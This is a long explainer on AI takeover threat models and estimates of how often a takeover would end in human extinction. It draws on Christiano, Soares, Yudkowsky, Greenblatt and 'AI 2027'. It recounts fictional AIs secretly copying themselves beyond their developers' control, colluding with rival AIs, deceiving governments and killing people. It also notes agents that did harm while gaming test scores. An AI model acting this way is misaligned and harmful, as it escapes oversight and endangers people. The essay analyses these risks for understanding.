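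The example of horses supports both sides of the argument. It shows how quickly a population can shrink once its labour loses its value. It also shows that weak and patchy human affection was enough to save millions of animals, even though the owners who kept horses for pleasure weren't trying to preserve the species.

Christiano mainly objects that the essay doesn't address this question. If an AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing, he argues, its slightest preference about them would matter more than anything it could gain from their land or their atoms. Soares deliberately left that question aside. But his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a larger claim that depends on the answer. It says in *The Problem* (2024) that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction.

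### An AI that wants people dead

Tiny preferences could also work against people, and Christiano lists several that might. An AI might care about turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre, in which case the asteroids would be no substitute. It might be so impatient that it hated any delay in colonising space. Or it might slightly dislike humans. Saving everyone and killing everyone could both take an AI so little effort that a slight preference might decide which it did.

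It is less clear why an AI would come to hate people, especially one trained to be useful to them. Most of the forecasters' reasons for expecting extinction involved AIs removing a threat or using up resources, and some forecasters thought that AIs would have no ill intent. An AI might learn resentment from human stories of slaves and masters, but this is a guess. In the incidents of July 2026, the agents did harm while trying to raise their test scores, and investigators reported no sign that they wanted to hurt people for its own sake.

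Somebody could also give an AI this goal deliberately. Very few people want humanity to end, but one person with access to a sufficiently powerful system would be enough. If the AI later escaped its owner's control and kept the goal, it would meet RAND's first requirement.

An AI that wanted everyone dead would be worse than an indifferent one because it would search for survivors. An indifferent AI's industry might miss a settlement in a deep mine or a base on the Moon, at least for a while.

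### Two stories of extinction

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that people who write about sudden loss of control tend to concentrate on prevention and seldom work out a concrete scenario. It breaks one fictional example into a hazard (a superintelligent AI), an event (the AI makes biological weapons and drones) and a consequence (extinction). The AI has to be competent, but it doesn't have to intend the catastrophe. This breakdown leaves out how much time passes between the loss of control and the deaths, which is where two well-known stories from 2025 are most informative.

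*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes one scenario. A fictional company, Galvanic, builds an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself onto computers the company doesn't control. People lose control of Sable at this point, although nobody notices. It steals money, recruits human helpers and eventually causes a pandemic that gives huge numbers of people cancer. The survivors depend on AI to design their treatments and on robots to replace the workers they have lost.

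Most people are still alive at this point because Sable needs their labour. The pandemic is a way for Sable to gain power, so the people it kills count as deaths during a takeover. The last people die later, after Sable has made itself much more intelligent and no longer needs their work. Its industry then consumes the planet. These deaths are a side effect of what Sable is building, and by then it isn't fighting anyone.

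Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, not as a prediction of the details. They are confident about the ending, just as an amateur can expect to lose to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. The comparison works well for the loss of control but less well for the deaths, because a chess game ends when the program wins, and the program's skill at winning doesn't indicate what it would do with the loser afterwards. The book's case that everyone would die therefore relies on Soares's argument about indifference.

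The other story is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It has two endings, which depend on a decision made near the end of 2027. By then an American company has evidence that its most advanced AI is misaligned. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials decides to keep using the AI for fear of falling behind China. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company. Over the next year, the successor wins the government's trust and gets a growing role in the economy and the armed forces.

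People lose control during these months, but nobody dies as a result. Many grow richer, and the AI seems to be doing a good job. It secretly reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, and together they create a successor that both governments believe will enforce a peace treaty. This resembles the commenter's idea of AIs making a bargain that excludes humanity.

The AI kills everyone in mid-2030, more than two years after the committee's decision. It has been building factories and solar panels around human settlements, and it decides that people are too much in the way. It releases engineered diseases that kill most people within hours, then uses drones to kill the rest, including those in bunkers and submarines. As in Soares's argument, the AI wants the space. But here it kills people deliberately, and it succeeds because it already has the robots, laboratories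 and trust that RAND's imaginary attacker would have had to obtain in secret.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story and that he now expected advanced AI to arrive around 2030. This revision didn't alter the order of events in the race ending.

A more basic criticism is that people might see the attack coming. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that a disease could hardly spread around the world unnoticed if enough places continuously sequenced circulating viruses. He also finds the AI 2027 scenario lopsided, because a world that develops nanobots and Dyson swarms by 2030, as this one does, should also be able to put good defences almost everywhere, even if government offices in 2025 still ran on paper.

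This is a strong objection to any plan an AI has to carry out while people, or other AIs on their side, are still running the defences. It would probably make the pandemic in Yudkowsky and Soares's story much harder to start, since Sable is still in hiding when it strikes. The objection is weaker against the race ending, because by mid-2030 the AI in that story is involved in nearly everything governments do and would presumably control the virus detectors as well.

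## Why an AI in control might keep people alive

An AI that ran the power stations, the armies and the virus detectors could kill everyone, but it could also keep everyone alive with a tiny share of its resources. People who expect some of humanity to survive a takeover usually start from how little this would take, then look for a motive, however slight, that would lead an AI to do it.

### What it would cost

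The main drawback for an AI of keeping people alive is that, if it held back its industry enough to keep Earth habitable, its machines would set out for other stars a little later. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on takeover deaths, thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

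A month's delay matters only because the universe is expanding. Every year, a few distant galaxies move too far away for anything leaving our galaxy to reach them, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that each year of delay loses about three of them, or one part in 5 billion. The proportion is much the same for slower spacecraft, down to about 2% of the speed of light. The table shows the share lost to shorter delays and the dollar value of the same share of the world's yearly output, taking that output as $100 trillion.

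| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Same share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | $55 a year |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | $1,700 a year |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | $20,000 a year |

Christiano puts an AI's total gain from killing everyone at between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources it could eventually have. That range corresponds to delays of between two days and five years by Ord's figures, so a month falls well within it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of the world's output is about $100 a year. Human societies would willingly spend far more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

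The AI would lose more from a delay if alien civilisations were also expanding, because they would take galaxies that it could otherwise have had. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that any expanding aliens must be at least 100 million light years away, or they would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million by delaying a year. By that estimate, it would lose just under a billionth by delaying a month.

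An AI might want to wait anyway. Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, or the project that much more likely to succeed. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would take the time to make sure its successors shared its goals before it launched probes it might lose control of. If it built its first factories on Mars in the meantime, it might lose very little by leaving people alone.

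The resources an AI would need to keep people alive also depend on what it preserves. Redwood Research estimates that protecting Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take fewer, and scanning their brains and running them as software would take fewer still, perhaps about a trillionth. An AI with only a very weak wish to keep people alive might choose the option that uses the least, so the argument that survival would take few resources supports the survival of human minds more than the survival of a living planet.

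In absolute terms, three galaxies a year is a loss of thousands of stars every second, so an AI that waited a month would give up billions of stars. Soares argues that a truly indifferent AI would have no reason to accept that loss.

### Concern left over from training

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because it would give up very little by doing so. If an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors but left a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he spent $77 on a fancy cookie, it would be because he wanted the cookie.

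Arnault does give money away when he cares about the cause. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, his family and company pledged €200 million towards rebuilding the cathedral, about a thousandth of his fortune. So Yudkowsky's example refutes the argument he meant it to answer, that an AI will leave Earth alone because space is big, but it doesn't show what an AI would do if it cared slightly about people.

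Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care slightly about humans. In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he argued that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing in return. People kill cows for some gain, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small one. Christiano is confident that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed. An AI with a thousandth of that concern would still devote a billionth of its resources to what humans want.

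Humans are only one example, but they are the only minds of this sort observed so far, and Christiano sees no good reason to think they are exceptionally kind. AI systems also learn by imitating humans, and their developers expect them to at least appear kind. If an AI's preferences are a messy mixture, as human preferences are, they could easily include a slight concern for people. Training would put very little pressure on a preference that small.

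An AI might also leave people alone without being especially fond of them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture might acquire a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans, but it would avoid harming those who already existed, just as it would with any other intelligent species.

Yudkowsky, like Soares, doubts that developers could make an AI care even slightly about people. He thinks human kindness came from a string of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived mostly among allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI's training repeats none of this history. As Christiano summarises the view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and AIs practically none.

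Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list of accidents. If ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, kindness has many possible sources, and other minds would probably have a few of their own. This seems the better reading of the list, though it supports a wide range of probabilities that an AI would care about people, rather than a high one. Christiano says he could accept a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care, or even a somewhat higher one, but not near-certainty.

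Christiano takes one objection seriously. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, and might have made them less kind if it had kept optimising them once they were clever. Developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness lowered an AI's score during training, it would eventually disappear. He doubts that kindness would usually lower the score, but an AI that spent long enough learning to break into other people's computers might be an exception.

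### A slight preference may not get a slight share

Even an AI that cared about people might decide that sparing them wasn't worth the delay. A reader of Redwood Research's essay used invented numbers to describe an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would lose 8 billion points by killing all 8 billion people, as many as it would gain from 8 million stars. The reader assumed that this penalty would be enough to save people, because it is much larger than what the AI would gain from the solar system, though much smaller than what it would gain from everything it could reach.

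Ord's figures suggest otherwise. Even by his lowest estimate of the number of stars, a month's delay would lose about 12 billion of them, 1,500 times as many as this AI thinks humanity is worth. The AI would delay its expansion for less than half an hour. To wait a month, it would have to value each human life at about one and a half stars.

Christiano avoids this problem by measuring concern as a share of resources. A woman who gives 1% of her income to a cat shelter will give more after a pay rise, without weighing each cat against everything else she could buy. Similarly, an AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for people would spend that share on them however much it had. An AI that compared all uses of its resources on a single scale might spend nothing on people. Christiano expects AI preferences to be more like the woman's, since he suspects that most minds don't have very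 simple or coherent preferences. Yudkowsky expects at least one of an AI's goals to be open-ended, so that the AI could always achieve a little more by using a little more energy.

Soares raises a related worry that an AI might always find a better use for its resources. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI could care about people in the same way and still never use any resources to help the people who actually exist, because it would always prefer to use those resources for something slightly different.

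### An improved humanity

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count replacing people with an optimised imitation as sparing them. He compares this to how people might preserve nature. They might end wild animals' suffering and adjust the rest to their own taste, and the result wouldn't really be nature any more.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this exchange took place, expects something similar. He doubts that an AI's kindness would survive reflection. The AI would ask why it should favour the people who exist over all the people who could exist, and it would probably come to favour some idealised human that real people don't live up to. Habryka thinks he would more likely than not reach the same conclusion about existing minds himself, given enough time to reflect.

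Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to how others respond. If you tried to help some creatures and they thought your help was as bad as murder, you would try something else. Another commenter added that anyone afraid of ruining the lives of an alien species could just leave them alone.

Soares doubts that good intentions would be enough. If an AI granted everyone's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would survive their own choices. Plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies and would commit to them permanently if they could. It is also unclear what it would mean to satisfy a baby's preferences, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up.

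These difficulties are good reasons to doubt that a slightly kind AI would give people a wonderful future, but weaker reasons to expect it to kill them. An AI could leave a baby with its parents without working out what the baby really wants. Habryka's point is more serious, because an AI that preferred idealised humans might see no reason to keep existing people alive. But if that took only a billionth of its resources, it could do so and still create idealised humans.

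However, an AI that spared everyone alive might still cause human extinction. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* hated factory farming enough to spend a large fraction of their resources on ending it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. An AI with this attitude to humans might look after everyone alive and prevent them from having children. Humanity would then be extinct in little more than a century, though nobody would have died early.

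Another commenter asked why an AI that had picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have picked up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power or of watching enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI's wishes for people could easily conflict with what people want. He disputed only the confident claim that it would have no such wishes.

### Somebody else might pay

An AI that didn't care about people might keep them alive if it got something in exchange. People themselves would have little to offer. Some nevertheless conclude that a superintelligence would always want to trade with humans, because economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything (the principle of comparative advantage).

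Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours to make them, and the other needs 50. If the first country makes extra buns and trades them for some of the second's hot dogs, the first needs only 25 hours and the second only 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist. If the second country's land were worth more to the first than the trade, the first could become richer still by seizing it, as European settlers often did in the Americas.

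People might try to get a promise from the AI while it still needed their help. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* predicts that this wouldn't work. An AI is unlikely to have anything like a human sense of honour, and once it became superintelligent, nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

An AI might keep people alive if it expected to be able to sell them to aliens later. As it spread through space, it could eventually meet other civilisations, and some of them might want humans to exist, out of kindness or to keep some in a zoo. The AI would need only one interested buyer. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that aliens could be a better hope for humans than the AI itself, because there may be many alien civilisations, and a few might care about humans even if the average one didn't.

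Soares agreed that an AI might well save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks this has little to do with what people mean when they ask why an AI would kill them. If it destroyed everyone's bodies and some aliens revived the recordings a billion years later, most people would say they had died in the meantime. An AI interested only in the sale would also have a reason to prefer recordings, since they take far fewer resources to keep than living people do.

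Aliens might not want humans in particular either. The reader who proposed the points example argued that aliens would have to be sad that humans were gone, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for, and that kindness alone wouldn't be enough. This reader put the chance that an AI would have any reason to care about people even slightly at 10–15% at most, whereas Redwood Research thinks it much more likely than not.

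### Bargains with strangers

Some proposed bargains don't require the two sides to meet. Imagine two villages on opposite sides of an impassable mountain, each with a shrine that the other village cares about. The villages can't exchange messages, but each knows the other's habits well enough to predict what it will do. Each village looks after the shrine on its side because it expects the other to do the same, and would stop if it expected otherwise. Philosophers call this acausal trade because neither side does anything that affects the other.

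An AI that took over might keep people alive as part of a trade with humans who had avoided a takeover. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, and humanity might succeed in aligning superintelligence in some of them. Those humans could use a few of their planets for whatever the AIs in other branches want, but only if those AIs would spare the people in their power. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to take the deal if it cared about how many paperclips existed anywhere, even though it would never see the ones made for it.

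Another version is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many minds that reason much as this AI does. The AI's decision to be considerate would then be evidence that they will be considerate too, including towards the things it values, so it wouldn't need to make a deal with anyone in particular. Christiano thinks this could be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that mattered a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

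Matolcsi quotes three objections that Soares has made to trade between branches. The most interesting is that a forecaster's 20% chance of success may reflect uncertainty about something already settled, in which case nearly all branches will turn out alike, rather than humanity succeeding in 20% of them. If success now required 75 lucky coin flips, humanity would succeed in only one branch in about 40 billion trillion. That is roughly the number of stars within reach, so the survivors could give only about one star for each failed branch, even if they kept none.

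Matolcsi answers that the AI could also consider branches that split off before today. Human civilisations that split from ours 200 years ago could make the same offer, if they were similar enough to ours to think of it. The odds then depend much less on whether our own civilisation is already doomed, but those distant relatives would have to care about people with whom they share only some ancestors.

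Soares also objects that the survivors might not know what the AIs elsewhere wanted, since one might be making paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks the survivors could find out what sorts of AI tend to emerge by simulating how people build them. Soares's other objection is that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for themselves. Matolcsi concedes that someone who wanted only to maximise total happiness would refuse the deal, since it gives up several planets to save one. But many people would gladly give up a few planets to stop an AI from killing people like their friends and children, and he plans to be one of them.

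### A test with a prize

Matolcsi also describes a more concrete version of this bargain, meant to work even on an AI that doesn't think much about other branches. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls it "anthropic capture".

Humans who had aligned a superintelligence would run many simulations of civilisations that were about to build one. An AI that had only just taken over couldn't tell these simulations from reality. If it left the simulated people unharmed, the humans running the test would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, or started investigating whether its world was real, they would stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

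An AI that took over the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these tests. Suppose that it wants only planets, and that sparing people means giving up Earth. It loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation. It therefore does better on average by sparing people if the chance of a simulation is above one in 11, or about 9%, by its own estimate. The reward would have to be much bigger to compensate the AI for delay, since a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy. Matolcsi thinks that enough people would contribute for the rewards to reach one part in 10 million of humanity's resources, which would more than make up for that loss.

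The AI would also have to act early. As it explored more of the universe, it would become more confident that its world was real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much. The rules therefore require it to rewrite its own code before it gets much smarter, so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It would then be unable to change its mind when it realised that there was no prize.

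The AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq replied that an AI that had won could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore people. If it had always been much more likely to win than humanity, it could put more resources into simulations than the humans could. Bushnaq argued that the people in a losing world could expect only as much as their original chance of winning was worth, which might get them one more year instead of a billion. Matolcsi replied to similar criticism that the first AI to take over might not reason so perfectly, and that humans would be the most obvious suspects for running the test.

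The plan also depends on the successful humans keeping their side of the bargain. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, advised people not to commit now, because acausal trade is potentially dangerous and they could think about it more carefully later. Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories used in these debates, doubted that such a commitment was possible. Dai gave the example of a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an AI might accept the deal even if it saw a 50% chance that the humans would keep their promise. In the example with ten planets, the AI would then need to put the chance that it was in a simulation above one in six.

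Current AI systems sometimes suspect they are in a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the AI Security Institute's experiments, and the suspicion doesn't seem to make them careful. Matolcsi's argument depends on an AI worrying about whoever is running the simulation, but the AI might instead conclude that nobody real will get hurt. He admits that an AI might not take imaginary simulators seriously, or might suspect so many different ones that it couldn't guess what they wanted. Some AIs might also have such horrible goals that nobody would be willing to give them a planet.

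### When a slight motive fails

These motives matter most for an AI that would otherwise kill people as a side effect of building its industry. They would do much less to restrain one still fighting for control, because a reward of ten planets or a faint concern for human life would count for little against the chance to rule the universe. Matolcsi doubts that such an AI would drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might drop them on the United States if that improved its chances of winning.

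Redwood Research describes three conditions in which a slight motive might fail to save people even after the AI had won. The first is impatience. Ord's one part in 60 billion is what an AI would lose from a month's delay if it didn't mind when it got its resources. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose nearly 1% of what it wanted, around 500 million times as much. Redwood Research considers slight concern inadequate once a month's delay would make the AI lose much more than one part in a million, which would happen if it discounted the future by only a few thousandths of a percent a year. But an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, particularly if success would take years, and it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans that rewarded it immediately.

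A race between AIs, which Christiano also fears, could mean that saving people takes more resources than any AI is willing to give up. Each AI might give up a billionth of its resources to save people, but perhaps none would give up half, and an AI could lose that much just by slowing down. An AI with no interest in rapid growth couldn't protect people just by staying out of the race, because the others would expand anyway unless it persuaded or forced them to stop.

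Finally, an AI might slightly prefer people to live but never act on that preference. Human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even cheap ones. Every director of a building firm might be happy to spend $100 to save a hedgehog's nest, but a digger will still destroy it if nobody is responsible for checking for hedgehogs. Redwood Research thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI, since an AI planning the industry of an entire solar system might be better than a building firm at keeping track of small things.

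## Estimates of how often a takeover would end in extinction

In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates the odds that an AI would have some motive to spare people and that this motive would be strong enough. He guesses that a takeover would end in human extinction about 25% of the time, and that on average it would kill about half of the people alive. He calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he gives nearly every number he used, so readers can change any they disagree with and recalculate.

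### Greenblatt's calculation

The 25% estimate depends on Greenblatt's 300-year limit and his broad definition of death, which includes drastic alteration without consent. The definition also counts people as dead if an AI scans them and runs them as software, provided they would object on reflection.

Under the 300-year limit, an AI that prevented people from having children would count as causing extinction, but one that kept people in a reserve for four centuries and then closed it would not. Greenblatt also excludes cases in which people make an informed decision to die out.

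Most of the risk in his estimate comes from the AI's industry making Earth uninhabitable. He works it out as follows:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because somebody else would reward it.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or in a race. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, for a motive that exists and works.
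3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth over a thousandth of the AI's resources. This would probably overcome the obstacles in step 2, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. The chance that people are safe from industry rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. He therefore puts the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity at around 25%, slightly below the remaining 28%.
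5. In 15% of takeovers, industry kills literally everyone.

Greenblatt doesn't explain the last step, but he also gives a 15% chance that the AI has no motive to spare people, in which case he expects everyone to die. An AI with a weak motive to spare people might let most of them die but still keep a few in a shelter, which would account for the other 10%.

He then adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI actively wants people dead, and a 5% chance that it kills everyone in order to win or keep power. With the earlier 15%, these add up to 24%. Strictly, the chance of escaping all three dangers is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of extinction. Greenblatt's "~25%" is a fair rounding of either total.

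He estimates that about 35% of people die in takeovers that somebody survives. The expected share of people killed in a takeover is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%. The 35% is consistent with his estimates for each cause. When no cause kills everyone, industry kills about a sixth of people on average, the takeover itself about a fifth, and hostile AIs about 3%. Multiplying the shares who survive each cause gives 64%, so 36% die.

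Someone alive at the time would thus be about twice as likely to die in a takeover as humanity would be to go extinct.

### The number that matters most

One reader put the chance that an AI would have any motive to spare people at 10–15% at most, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. The reader gave 1% to concern for people left over from training, 1% to a bargain with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% to aliens who might want humans alive.

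The table shows the results of the calculation with one input changed at a time. The calculation assumes, as Greenblatt's numbers suggest, that industry kills everyone whenever the AI has no motive to spare people.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction given a takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Extinction through hostility twice as likely (8%) | 26% |
| Extinction during the takeover twice as likely (10%) | 27% |
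| 50% chance of any motive to spare people | 54% |
| 15% chance of any motive | 86% |
| 10% chance of any motive | 91% |

With the critic's odds, extinction goes from unlikely to nearly certain. Extinction is still slightly more likely than not under those odds if industry kills everyone in only about half of the cases where a motive is missing or fails, which is the overall proportion in Greenblatt's figures.

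The motive affects the total most, largely because people disagree about it so much. Changing the other inputs by as much could affect the total equally. One commenter on the Redwood Research essay thought that killing people to secure a takeover was by far the most plausible route to extinction. Raising the input for that route from 5% to 50% would bring the total to 59%.

Another commenter thought Greenblatt had the second input backwards, because a slight concern would normally not be enough. Greenblatt replied that his 85% covers only AIs willing to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of their resources for people, not those with a milder preference. This restriction makes his 20% more plausible but his 85% less plausible.

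Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the same discussion. He put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide enough of a reward at 75%, but only if the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered it more for something else. He raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity from 25% to perhaps 35%, and of effective extinction to perhaps 25%. If the 25% also refers to industry alone, the total chance of extinction is about a third.

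A third participant put the chance that trade would save people at 50% at most and the chance that kindness would at 25% at most, but favoured much lower numbers for both. Even at those upper limits, if the two were independent, the chance that neither would save people would be 37.5%.

### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it causes outright extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo. He says these figures imply that, given a takeover, about 89% of people would die in expectation.

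Levin doesn't show the calculation, but the 89% can be reproduced if "takeover" means the outcomes in which more than 1% of people die, which make up 37% of his forecast. Outcomes in which nearly everyone dies account for 29 of those 37 percentage points. If half of humanity dies on average in the outcomes that make up the other eight, the expected share of people who die is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%.

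On this reading, Levin's figure excludes takeovers that kill almost no one, while Greenblatt's includes them. If AI takes over with almost no deaths in 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points, the expected share falls to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. If it does so in 20 of them, the share falls to 58%, not far above Greenblatt's 50%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from what each counts as a takeover.

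They do disagree about how many takeovers would kill billions of people and leave billions alive. Levin thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately. Either they would win before the AI gained a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that societies hold out against a danger until their defences fail, and then collapse. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and then the death toll may jump more than tenfold.

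He also compares a takeover to an air accident. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill roughly a third or a half of the people on board. He thinks a superintelligence's abilities and intentions would likewise have to fall within a very narrow range for it to kill about half of humanity.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because everyone on board goes through the same crash at the same moment. Disasters that reach people at different times and places often kill an intermediate share. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. An AI that changed the whole planet's climate would be more like a plane crash, and one that used force only where people resisted would be more like the Black Death. Levin's point about resistance also depends on people still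 having the means to resist. In the takeover Greenblatt describes, the AI already holds effectively all the power, and in the race ending of "AI 2027" people hand over those means long before they see any reason to resist.

Levin also expects misaligned AI to be irrational, because AI systems that defy people today have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona. If he is right, calculations about what an AI would lose by sparing people might not predict its behaviour. The incidents of July 2026 only partly support him, since Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was confused but OpenAI's agents were well organised.

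### Christiano's guesses from 2023

Paul Christiano's best guess in 2023 was a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later one by smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A takeover accounted for 11 of those percentage points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for the remaining nine.

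Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people. Christiano used "most" to mean more than half of humanity, and said that this probability was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die. So he and Greenblatt both expect a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average. But the 11% includes takeovers that leave three billion people alive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction.

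His most widely quoted number is 46%, for the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He got it by adding three figures:

- 22% for takeover, whether or not anyone dies
- 9% for extinction without a takeover
- 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo

The 46% often appears in lists of extinction estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes it in one, directly after a sentence about AI researchers' estimates of "extinction risk", although the text below the list notes that definitions of doom vary. Most people survive in more than half of the futures that the 46% covers. Multiplying Christiano's 22% for takeover by Greenblatt's 25% for extinction after a takeover gives 5.5% for a takeover that kills everyone, about an eighth of the 46%.

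Christiano gave his figures in 2023. He asked readers to treat them as having half a significant digit, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. More recently, Buck Shlegeris, who mostly agrees with Greenblatt's essay, put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover would lead to extinction gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction.

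The same arithmetic can be used to check claims about extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave extinction at least a 10% chance. Someone who gave extinction at least a 10% chance, accepted Greenblatt's 25%, and thought AI would cause extinction only through a takeover would have to consider a takeover at least 40% likely.

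### Surveys that combine the two outcomes

AI researchers' answers are harder to interpret, because the best-known survey combines extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The group contacted around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

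| What might cause this outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Someone could answer 5% while considering extinction almost impossible, though news reports often shorten the result to a 5% chance of extinction. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of takeover at 10% and thinks one takeover in ten would kill everyone. Her answer is 10% if she counts life under AI rule as severe disempowerment, but it could be as low as 1% if she thinks a comfortable life under AI rule is much less severe than extinction. Two researchers who expect the same future could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

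The first two versions don't isolate takeover either, because they would include extinction caused by people using an obedient AI. The third version excludes this case by specifying a failure of control, so its median should be no higher than the first version's, but it is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that an outcome seems more plausible when a specific cause is given.

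Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question, and reports critics' complaint that such speculation distracts from present harms, including discrimination and threats to privacy. People have also questioned who takes the survey, since only 15% of those contacted did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people who were already worried about AI can't account for that figure.

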